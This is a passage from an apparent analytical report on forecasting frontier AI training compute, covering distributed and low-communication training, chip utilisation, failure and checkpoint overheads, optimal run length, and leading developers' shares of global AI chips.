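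Such a cluster would have about 3.7 million GB200 GPUs. At 30% utilisation it could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, so only gradients travel between sites.

Epoch AI extrapolates from Bergsma and colleagues and estimates that the critical batch size for this run is 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites have to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre, and sending 72 trillion 16-bit gradients at 6 Pbps takes another 0.2 seconds, so the exchange is just within the limit.

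The network would be cheap compared with the GPUs and data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, or $410 million in total. The racks of GPUs would cost about $150 billion, and the data centres to house them about $90 billion. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 2% to the cost of the GPUs and data centres.

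The weakest part of this calculation is the batch size, which is extrapolated to 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. If batches above 63 million tokens were wasteful, the run would need a step every 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would add about 80% to the training time unless it overlapped with computing. The company would then have to build faster links, use a smaller model or synchronise less often. Epoch AI also assumes that coordination within each site already works well at this scale.

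The calculation is pessimistic in other respects, because it treats the whole run as pretraining, where a model learns from a fixed body of text. A growing share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many problems and learns from its best-scoring attempts. The chips that produce the attempts need only an occasional copy of the updated model, which can be a few steps out of date. The American company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines in this way to train its model INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the machines producing attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

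Developers have trained large models across more than one data centre. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI, and has also trained models across multiple campuses. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its staff said they had pretrained it in several data centres at once. Microsoft is building a network between its AI data centres that it says will allow training "across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

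These companies still prefer very large single sites where they can get the power. A distributed run has more links that can break, needs permits from more authorities and is harder to manage. It also limits the choice of training method, since any method that works across several sites also works at one, but some methods work only at one. Epoch AI expects companies to choose a network of sites mainly for clusters above ten gigawatts. In a forecast, the power available at one site is therefore a weak upper bound on the size of a run.

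### Synchronising less often

Another approach is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results. The sites then average how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange. Suppose a parameter started at 1.00 and is now 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. Plain averaging would set it to 0.92, down 0.08 from where it started. DiLoCo treats this average movement as a gradient and adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

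If two sites shared the 405-billion-parameter run above, each would have to send 810 GB every 6 seconds, which requires about 1,100 Gbps even if the transfer overlaps completely with computing. Synchronising every 100 steps reduces the average to 11 Gbps, and sending each change in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it to less than 3 Gbps. Epoch AI reports that in the original tests, leaving up to 500 steps between exchanges reduced performance only slightly.

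Basic DiLoCo still needs a very fast link because each synchronisation sends all the parameters at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues. Every site must still keep the same pace, so one slow site delays the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes that requirement. Each group of chips trains independently, so a failed chip stops only its own group. Each group sends its updates in fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program combines the fragments that have arrived, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back.

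The program needs a rule for how long to wait for slower groups. The Google team tested this on a mixture of two TPU generations, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. Waiting for every group kept the chips doing useful work only 84% of the time. Not waiting at all raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait that fitted into spare network time kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0. Developers can therefore add older chips to a run, which raises N without new purchases.

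The same method can use capacity that is free for only part of a run. In one test, training used four times the usual number of chips whenever extra capacity was available. The run took 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2–5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

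Another estimate of the efficiency loss is less favourable. Epoch AI reads a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about three months. If the pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a conventional run, so the method suits a handful of large sites much better than thousands of small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) emphasises the same study's finding that DiLoCo works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary data parallelism.

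The two findings are compatible if the loss depends on both the number of groups and the size of the model. A moderate loss can also go unnoticed in benchmarks, because a 1.5-fold change in compute may move an average score by less than the noise between runs. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies had compared only prediction error, so there was little evidence on how the models perform after fine-tuning. Google's team has since reported that its method does not harm later training stages.

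The main weakness of the evidence is that the tests were small. Google's largest quality comparison with a published token count used a 5-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, or about 3e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network 357 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation, with the model learning almost as well. However, even a run with a model this large uses relatively little compute if it trains on few tokens. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with approximate agreement between sites, but it has been tested only up to about a billion parameters.

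According to Epoch AI, the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP by December 2025. One of them was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo on 1 trillion tokens. Its machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronising, so communication took up about 16% of their time. The finished model was about as capable as a conventionally trained one that used similar compute.

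Training runs over the internet have used about 20 times more compute each year since 2020, and at that rate they would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that would provide about 2e25 FLOP, enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's.

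## Utilisation and lost time in large clusters

Even with fast links, a cluster does much less useful arithmetic than its peak speed allows. Developers usually report utilisation, the U in C = N × P × U × T, as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = FLOP per token × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training takes roughly 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about 4 FLOP. Attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another, adds a little more, and this addition grows with the length of the text.

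ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has published enough detail about one test to check the formula. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs of the A100's generation, at 1.984 million tokens per second:

- FLOP per token: 6 × 1.75e11 = 1.05e12
- Useful rate: 1.05e12 × 1.984e6 = 2.08e18 FLOP/s
- Peak of the cluster: 12,288 × 3.12e14 = 3.83e18 FLOP/s
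- MFU: 2.08e18 ÷ 3.83e18 = 54.3%

ByteDance reports 55.2%, and attention, which adds up to 3% to the FLOP per token, explains the difference.

The MFU calculation for a mixture-of-experts model includes only the active parameters. Beam, a model by the American company Reflection, uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21%. Counting all the parameters would give an impossible 450%.

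### Figures that are easy to confuse with MFU

Hardware utilisation counts everything the chips calculate, including work they do twice. When memory is short, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them to compute the gradients. Doing this for the whole model raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A run with 40% MFU then has a hardware utilisation of 53%, but it trains no faster. This can make older results ambiguous. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs. If that includes recalculated work, the MFU was about 39%.

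Operators can also measure hardware utilisation directly from the chip. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) multiplies the share of time the matrix circuits are active by their clock speed relative to the maximum. Operators can use this measure for any job without knowing what model it trains, but it also counts computation on the zeros that software adds to pad a matrix to a convenient size.

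The number format in the denominator matters even more. A GB200 that does 1e15 useful FLOP/s reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak, 20% of its 8-bit peak and 10% of its 4-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, also uses the 16-bit peak. This convention makes runs easy to compare, but a 4-bit run could in principle score above 100%. A forecaster who multiplies such a score by the chip's 4-bit peak will overstate compute fourfold.

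Public measurements of utilisation in large 8-bit runs are hard to find, but the effect can be estimated from a 16-bit training step that takes 10 seconds at 40% MFU. The arithmetic would take 4 seconds at peak speed, and the other 6 seconds are lost. Switching to 8 bits halves the arithmetic to 2 seconds. If the losses stay the same, the step takes 8 seconds, so training speeds up 1.25-fold instead of twofold. MFU falls to 25% of the 8-bit peak, although it rises to 50% of the 16-bit peak. In practice the gain should be somewhat larger, because shorter numbers also take less time to move.

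MFU also leaves out the time when no training is happening. Developers separately report effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training steps. Beam's MFU averaged 18% over the whole run, including slow periods after restarts, and its effective training time was 77%. Multiplying the two gives 14% of peak over the 21.9 days of pretraining. The token count gives a similar answer, since training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3e24 FLOP, about 13% of what Reflection's 6,144 GB300 GPUs could have done at peak speed in that time.

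A forecaster who measures T in calendar days therefore needs a lower U than the published MFU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but took about 57. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) compared training compute with GPU-hours for models in Epoch AI's database and found that the chips typically delivered about 27% of their peak.

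### Where the rest of the peak goes

Some of the loss happens inside each chip. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and *FiDO* (2022) describes the effect with the "roofline" model:

Achievable FLOP/s = the lower of peak FLOP/s and (operations per byte fetched × bytes per second from memory)

An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 TB/s, so the chip must do roughly 300 operations per byte transferred to reach its 16-bit peak. The large matrix multiplications in training easily exceed that, because they apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. Other steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, do only a few operations per byte and leave the matrix circuits idle.

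Overlapping communication with calculation takes careful engineering. Reflection found that its code for rescaling numbers used so many of each GPU's cores that the communication software had to wait for free ones. Replacing that code shortened each training step by 10%.

Pipeline parallelism wastes more time when a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, because each copy of the model has fewer pieces of text to pass through its pipeline. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that MFU fell from 43% to 41% when the company increased the number of H100s from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens. In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), ByteDance reports a larger drop for the same reason, from 32.5% to 27.9%, with a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

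Developers can reduce the idle time by giving each group of chips several separate slices of the model instead of one. Using eight slices per group saves as much idle time as splitting the batch into eight times as many pieces, but the groups must send each other more messages.

In mixture-of-experts models, uneven expert load also slows training. If the busiest chip has 20% more tokens than the average, the expert layers take 20% longer because the other chips have to wait for it. Slow machines have the same effect in any model. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were substantially slower than the rest and that certain machines took about 10% longer to do the same calculations. Removing those machines raised MFU by roughly 0.7%. Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed its GPUs.

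ByteDance's tests on 256 GPUs show how much each kind of remedy can recover:

| Changes, applied one after another | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point (Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software) | 47.7% |
| Layers and attention redesigned for speed | 53.3% |
| Communication overlapped with arithmetic | 59.5% |
| More efficient code and other fixes | 62.3% |
| Batch three times as large | 65.3% |

About half of the gain came from changing the model's design or enlarging the batch, which other developers may not want to copy.

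### Llama 3, MegaScale and newer runs

ByteDance and Meta have since published figures on effective training time for other jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a three-month job, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers a recurring job at Meta. The MFU figures in the table are relative to the 16-bit peak.

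| Model or job | Chips | MFU | Effective training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, dense (speed test) | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 55% | – | Jiang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 16,384 H100s | 38–41% | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 352 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Several cluster sizes | 28–32% | – | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| ByteDance job | 9,600 GPUs | – | 97% | Wan and colleagues |
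| Meta job | About 32,000 GPUs | – | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Beam, mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

ByteDance measured its 55% utilisation in a speed test. It also describes a production run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, with over 100 restarts and more than 90% effective training time. The 55% figure is probably too optimistic for a real run. At the same scale, the unmodified Megatron-LM software reached 41%, close to Meta's result.

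Meta's 38% utilisation is for the stage of training with very long texts. Its paper also reports that training stopped 466 times in a 54-day period, 419 of them unexpectedly. The whole run must have taken longer than 54 days, although some later papers treat that as its full length. At 41% utilisation, 16,384 H100s would need about 66 days without any interruption to perform the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta budgeted.

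The mixture-of-experts models have much lower MFU than the dense ones. They move a lot of data between chips relative to the arithmetic they do. Beam also ran on newer chips, which could have done more arithmetic in each second they spent waiting. Reflection's 21% at full speed is less than half of the 46% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists for PaLM, a dense Google model trained on the same number of older chips.

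These developers may have made the right choice despite the lower MFU, because a mixture-of-experts model can reach the same performance with less arithmetic, even if the chips spend more time waiting. The saving in arithmetic belongs in algorithmic efficiency, A. A forecaster who uses a higher A for mixture-of-experts models but keeps the U of a dense model counts that saving and leaves out the extra waiting time.

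### How failures increase with the number of chips

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole job. If chips fail independently at the same average rate, N chips fail N times as often as one, so the mean time between failures falls as 1/N. The Llama 3.1 405B training run used 16,384 chips and had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average, or one per 51,000 chip-hours.

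GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 64%. (Meta's text gives 58.7%, but one of the percentages used to calculate that figure doesn't match its count.) The rate was one GPU fault per 79,000 GPU-hours, close to the 80,000–100,000 hours that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives as typical. The other interruptions came from software, networks and other parts of the servers, so a forecast based on GPU reliability alone would predict too few interruptions.

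*TrainMover* (2024) adds a figure for a smaller job at Meta. The table includes Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs. The 32,000-GPU job is assumed to use eight GPUs per server.

| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Meta job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
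| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The last column varies tenfold, so the number of chips is not all that matters. The 1/N rule is therefore useful for predicting the effect of enlarging a given cluster, but much less useful for comparing clusters with different hardware, software and operators. It may be too optimistic even within Meta. The failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job implies an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Meta's figure is every 18 minutes. Some kinds of failure may become more common as the network grows, or Meta may expect the larger cluster to be less reliable for other reasons.

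### How often to save

Developers limit the work lost to a failure by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimiser state. After a failure, they reload the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but adds more pauses to training.

Let s be the pause for each save, t the time between saves and F the mean time between failures. The pauses take up a share s ÷ t of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up t ÷ 2F. The total loss is

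Loss = s ÷ t + t ÷ 2F

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at t = √(2 × s × F). The minimum loss is then √(2 × s ÷ F). Each failure also requires a restart, and if that takes time R, it adds R ÷ F to the loss.

The next table assumes one failure per 50,000 chip-hours (about the rate for Llama 3.1 405B), a 5-second pause per save and a 10-minute restart.

| | 16,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
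|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 3.1 hours | 3 minutes |
| Best time between saves | 5.6 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Loss from saving and repeated work | 3% | 24% |
| Loss from restarts | 5% | Nearly all the remaining time |

At 16,000 chips the total loss is about 8%, which fits Meta's figure of over 90% effective training time. At a million chips, a 10-minute restart has only a 4% chance (exp(−10 ÷ 3)) of finishing before the next failure, so the job would hardly ever run. Faster chips don't help much, because a million H100-equivalents is still about 440,000 GB300s, which would be interrupted every four minutes at Beam's failure rate.

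The share of time lost to saving checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the share lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to the number of chips. Faster restarts therefore matter even more than faster saving in large clusters.

### Faster recovery

Saving a training run's progress is already quick. In ByteDance's 2024 system, each GPU spends several seconds copying its data to the server's ordinary memory, then resumes training while a background process writes the copy to storage. Wan and colleagues report that by 2025 ByteDance could save after every training step and lose less than 0.9% of its time. It keeps backup copies on other machines that are unlikely to fail together, so it doesn't have to fetch them from distant storage.

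Storage can still delay a restart. Reflection's checkpoints for Beam were 7.7 TB each. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that reloading checkpoints on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs used only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed, and saving them used only 16% of its maximum write speed, so better software could help without new hardware. A failure during a save can also ruin the checkpoint, which is why *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping two. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study has compared methods across different training set-ups on the same cluster with the same failures, so it is hard to tell which work best.

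Finding the faulty machine often takes longer than reloading. ByteDance usually notices an obvious failure within a minute and locates it in 2 to 15 minutes. Hidden faults take much longer to diagnose. One job that stopped without an error message took over an hour and a half, and finding GPUs that were silently miscalculating took more than eight hours of tests. ByteDance now removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the exact one, and replaces them with spares it has already tested. Reflection uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job. The other eight do less important work until the main job needs them.

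Reflection reduced lost training time by fixing such problems while pretraining Beam. The pretraining had 103 recoveries, and the median time from a failure to the next training step was 9.7 minutes. MFU then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal level, and in 19 cases another crash came first. For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection restarted with better fault detection, a different saving schedule and other fixes, and effective training time rose from 73% to 92%.

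Restarting also takes longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds in a cluster of 16,000 and about 200 seconds in a cluster of 98,000. A full restart of the larger cluster took about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

They divide the cluster into 10–20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so that only part of the cluster has to restart after a failure. When a GPU fails, its group goes offline and the others continue. The recovering group copies the latest parameters directly from a healthy group while the healthy groups train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step and catches up by receiving the same update as the other groups at the end.

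In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall for the whole cluster from 10 minutes to 3. Meta calculates that the shorter stall would raise effective training time to 80%, based on an estimated failure rate rather than a long run. It tested the method's effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

A three-minute stall would still be far too long for a million-chip cluster, which would have a failure every three minutes. The groups of chips would have to stop waiting for each other almost entirely, as in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. If the cluster were split into 100 independent groups of 10,000 chips, each group would have a failure every five hours, and a 10-minute restart would take up only about 3% of its time. Very large clusters could therefore avoid losing most of their time to failures by coordinating their groups more loosely, but nobody has publicly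 shown this at such a scale.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less fully

Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time and has to read its active parameters from memory for each one. In 16-bit arithmetic, each parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 operations, so generating a single answer takes one operation per byte read. An H100 has to perform about 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so generating one answer at a time limits it to about 0.3% utilisation.

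Writing many answers at once helps because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. With 100 answers, the limit rises to about a third of peak. However, the chip must also store and reread a record of the earlier text for each answer, which uses memory and bandwidth. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that batching raised the MFU of a text-and-audio model on one H100 from 0.1% to 10%. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 3.3%.

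Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's main reinforcement learning run, which lasted around four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts. About 80% of the chips generated attempts and the rest updated the model. As an illustration, if the generating chips ran at 10% MFU and the others at 14%, which is about Beam's level when training on moderately long texts, the average would be 11%. That is about half of the 21% that Beam reached in pretraining.

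In the simplest design, the whole cluster generates a set of attempts, waits for the last one to finish and then updates the model. Attempts vary greatly in length, so many chips run out of work early. An asynchronous design lets one set of chips generate continuously while another updates the model with whichever attempts are ready. Suppose generation takes 80 minutes of a 100-minute cycle and the chips are idle for half of those 80 minutes. Removing the idle time shortens the cycle to 60 minutes, a speed-up of 1.67. The memory limit remains, and attempts from too old a version of the model may be less useful for training.

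The asynchronous design also handles failures better. In Reflection's run, only about 16% of failures affected the chips that updated the model and forced a full restart. Reflection could repair the rest while the model continued to train, although interrupted attempts had to start over.

The growth of reinforcement learning could therefore lower average U even as each stage becomes more efficient. A developer that splits its chip time equally between pretraining at 40% and reinforcement learning at 11% averages about 25%.

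### How much is left to gain

Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would give a one-time 1.5-fold increase in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals three months of growth. Even 100% utilisation would give only a 2.5-fold increase, or about seven months of growth. A target of 60% is ambitious, since ByteDance's heavily tuned system exceeded it only when running on fewer than 1,000 GPUs.

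The 1.1-fold yearly rise that Epoch AI found in older models is a poor guide to the future, because mixture-of-experts models, narrower number formats and reinforcement learning tend to lower measured utilisation. A drop from 40% to 20% would cancel out about five months of growth. It is safest to keep U at the level of the forecast's starting run and enter any improvement as a one-time factor of at most 1.5. If the new run will use a different type of model or much more reinforcement learning, the forecaster should lower U first.

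## How long a run lasts and what share of computing it gets

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run without buying more chips by running it for longer. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth will end. Once a run takes most of a year, doubling its length means finishing long after rivals have released models trained on newer chips with newer methods.

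Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. At that rate, run length would grow from three months to 16 months in five years.

The share of a third comes from the older decomposition, in which run length grew 1.53-fold a year. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year while compute grows fivefold, longer runs account for only about a fifth of the growth. Compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer, and after five years it would be 5.4 times lower than if fivefold growth had continued.

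### The best length for a run with a deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run can get before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and wants the most compute from it by a date D. Computing per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, so a developer who starts later gets better chips but has less time to use them. A run of length L has to start at D − L, and it yields

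Compute = H × e^(g × (D − L)) × L

where H is the FLOP per dollar per year that chips deliver at time zero. The derivative of this with respect to L is H × e^(g × (D − L)) × (1 − g × L), which is zero when

L = 1 ÷ g

If a run lasts L days, starting it a day earlier makes it longer by a fraction 1/L but means using chips that are worse by a fraction g. The developer should start earlier as long as 1/L is larger than g.

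The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. A best run length of 15 months, or 1.25 years, means g = 0.8, which is growth of e^0.8 = 2.2-fold a year. A best length of nine months means g = 1.33, or 3.8-fold growth a year. The percentage increase is easily mistaken for g. Growth of 3.8-fold is an increase of 280%, and using 2.8 for g would give a best length of 4.3 months instead of nine.

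Better algorithms count towards g just as better chips do, because a developer who waits can use them too. Epoch's estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. Their combined growth is 4.05-fold a year, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, frontier runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

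Much of this uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch's range is twofold to sixfold a year, and going from the low end to the high end shortens the best run length from 12 months to 5.7 if nothing else changes. A forecaster who expects very fast algorithmic progress should therefore also expect shorter runs.

A run can also be a few months shorter or longer than the best length and lose little. With g at 1.40, a run of six months or a year achieves 94% of what the best length would, while three months gives 67% and 18 months gives 70%. A developer with another reason to finish early, such as a competitor's launch, would lose only about 6% by stopping at six months.

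### Improvements that a developer can adopt mid-run

Delaying a training run helps only with improvements that the developer would otherwise miss. If the training budget grows every year, a developer has a strong reason to wait for a larger budget when it must buy all its chips at the start, but much less reason when it can add chips during the run. Sevilla and colleagues calculated several cases, and in May 2026 added one in which the developer adds chips as money arrives but keeps the original algorithm.

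| What improves over time | Best length, 2022 growth rates | Best length, newer growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 15 months | 8.6 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, adding chips mid-run | 10.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, buying all chips at the start | 6.5 months | 5.2 months |

The last column applies their formulas to Epoch's newer rates. Longer runs cost more even on the same chips, so budget growth is calculated by dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs by the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length, which gives 2.5-fold a year.

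Epoch left growing budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. The case from May 2026 suggests that this reasoning is only partly right. When a cluster is growing fast, most of a run's compute comes near the end, but all of it uses the algorithm chosen at the beginning. Starting later therefore loses a little early compute but lets the whole run use a better algorithm. The trend in run length would have reached a 6.8-month limit around September 2026.

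If developers could also change the algorithm during a run, only better chips would be worth waiting for, and the limit on a run's length would be over three years. They can make some changes, for instance in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, but they can't easily change the basic design of a half-trained model.

### How long runs have been in practice

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 paper from a student research programme, tested this theory on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, within every limit Sevilla and colleagues proposed except the shortest. But the developers did not seem to be making the trade-off the theory describes. Their GPUs were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing they got per dollar, and longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones.

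The post also criticised the theory itself. New chips arrive every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months usually brings no better hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run, because the owner can use them for the next model. This favours shorter runs on more chips. A developer who could rent any number of chips for any period would rent an enormous number just before the deadline, and only the difficulty of splitting one run across so many chips rules that out.

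An Epoch staff member replied in a comment that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The staff member still expected runs to stay within a limit of about a year, which seems reasonable. The theory roughly indicates when a run has become too long, even if nobody uses it to choose a schedule.

Developers have disclosed few run lengths since. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, and the trend gives about four months for a model released then. That is within Epoch's range, though GPT-4.5 may be one of the 38 models used to calculate the trend. Reflection trained Beam in only about seven weeks in 2026, counting pretraining and the main reinforcement learning run, but Beam was far smaller than the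 frontier models the trend describes.

A run's calendar length can also overstate its computing time. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained models on part of Amazon's Project Rainier in the evenings and paused training during the day, when customers needed the chips. A six-month run that gets its chips for ten hours a day amounts to two and a half months of continuous training.

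### How fast the hardware behind a run has grown

When runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power that developers devote to a run. According to a preview version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the hardware used has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If both figures are right, the annual growth factor for training compute would halve once runs stopped getting longer.

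The 2.4 is probably too low. Runs would have had to double in length every year to make up the difference, but Epoch found that they grew 1.4-fold a year. In the same analysis, Epoch estimated how much compute the hardware behind 19 models with known run lengths could have delivered in one year, by dividing each model's compute by the duration of its run and multiplying by one year. The result grew 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.3). Since every run is scaled to the same length, this is also the growth rate of the useful computing power, and it agrees much better with the 3.6 above.

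Epoch projects that actual runs will reach a full year around March 2029. This is later than the 2027 date mainly because Epoch assumes a limit of 12 months instead of 8.6. The preview gives two conflicting confidence intervals for the date, one from 2026 to 2036, so the projection adds little precision.

In a projection, longer runs are best treated as a one-time gain. Extending a four-month run to between six and nine months multiplies compute by 1.5 to 2.25. If the starting run already took six months, extending it multiplies compute by at most 1.5.

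### How much of the world's computing the developers use

To grow faster than that, developers need more chips, or they can give a run a larger share of the ones they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each of five leading developers used in December 2025, for all purposes:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Share of 16 million worldwide |
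|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, 12 million. Epoch therefore gives OpenAI's share as a range, 10–15%. The five medians add up to 38% of the 16 million and about half of the 12 million.

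The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the larger ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips, using the mix that NVIDIA was selling each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the estimate from power.

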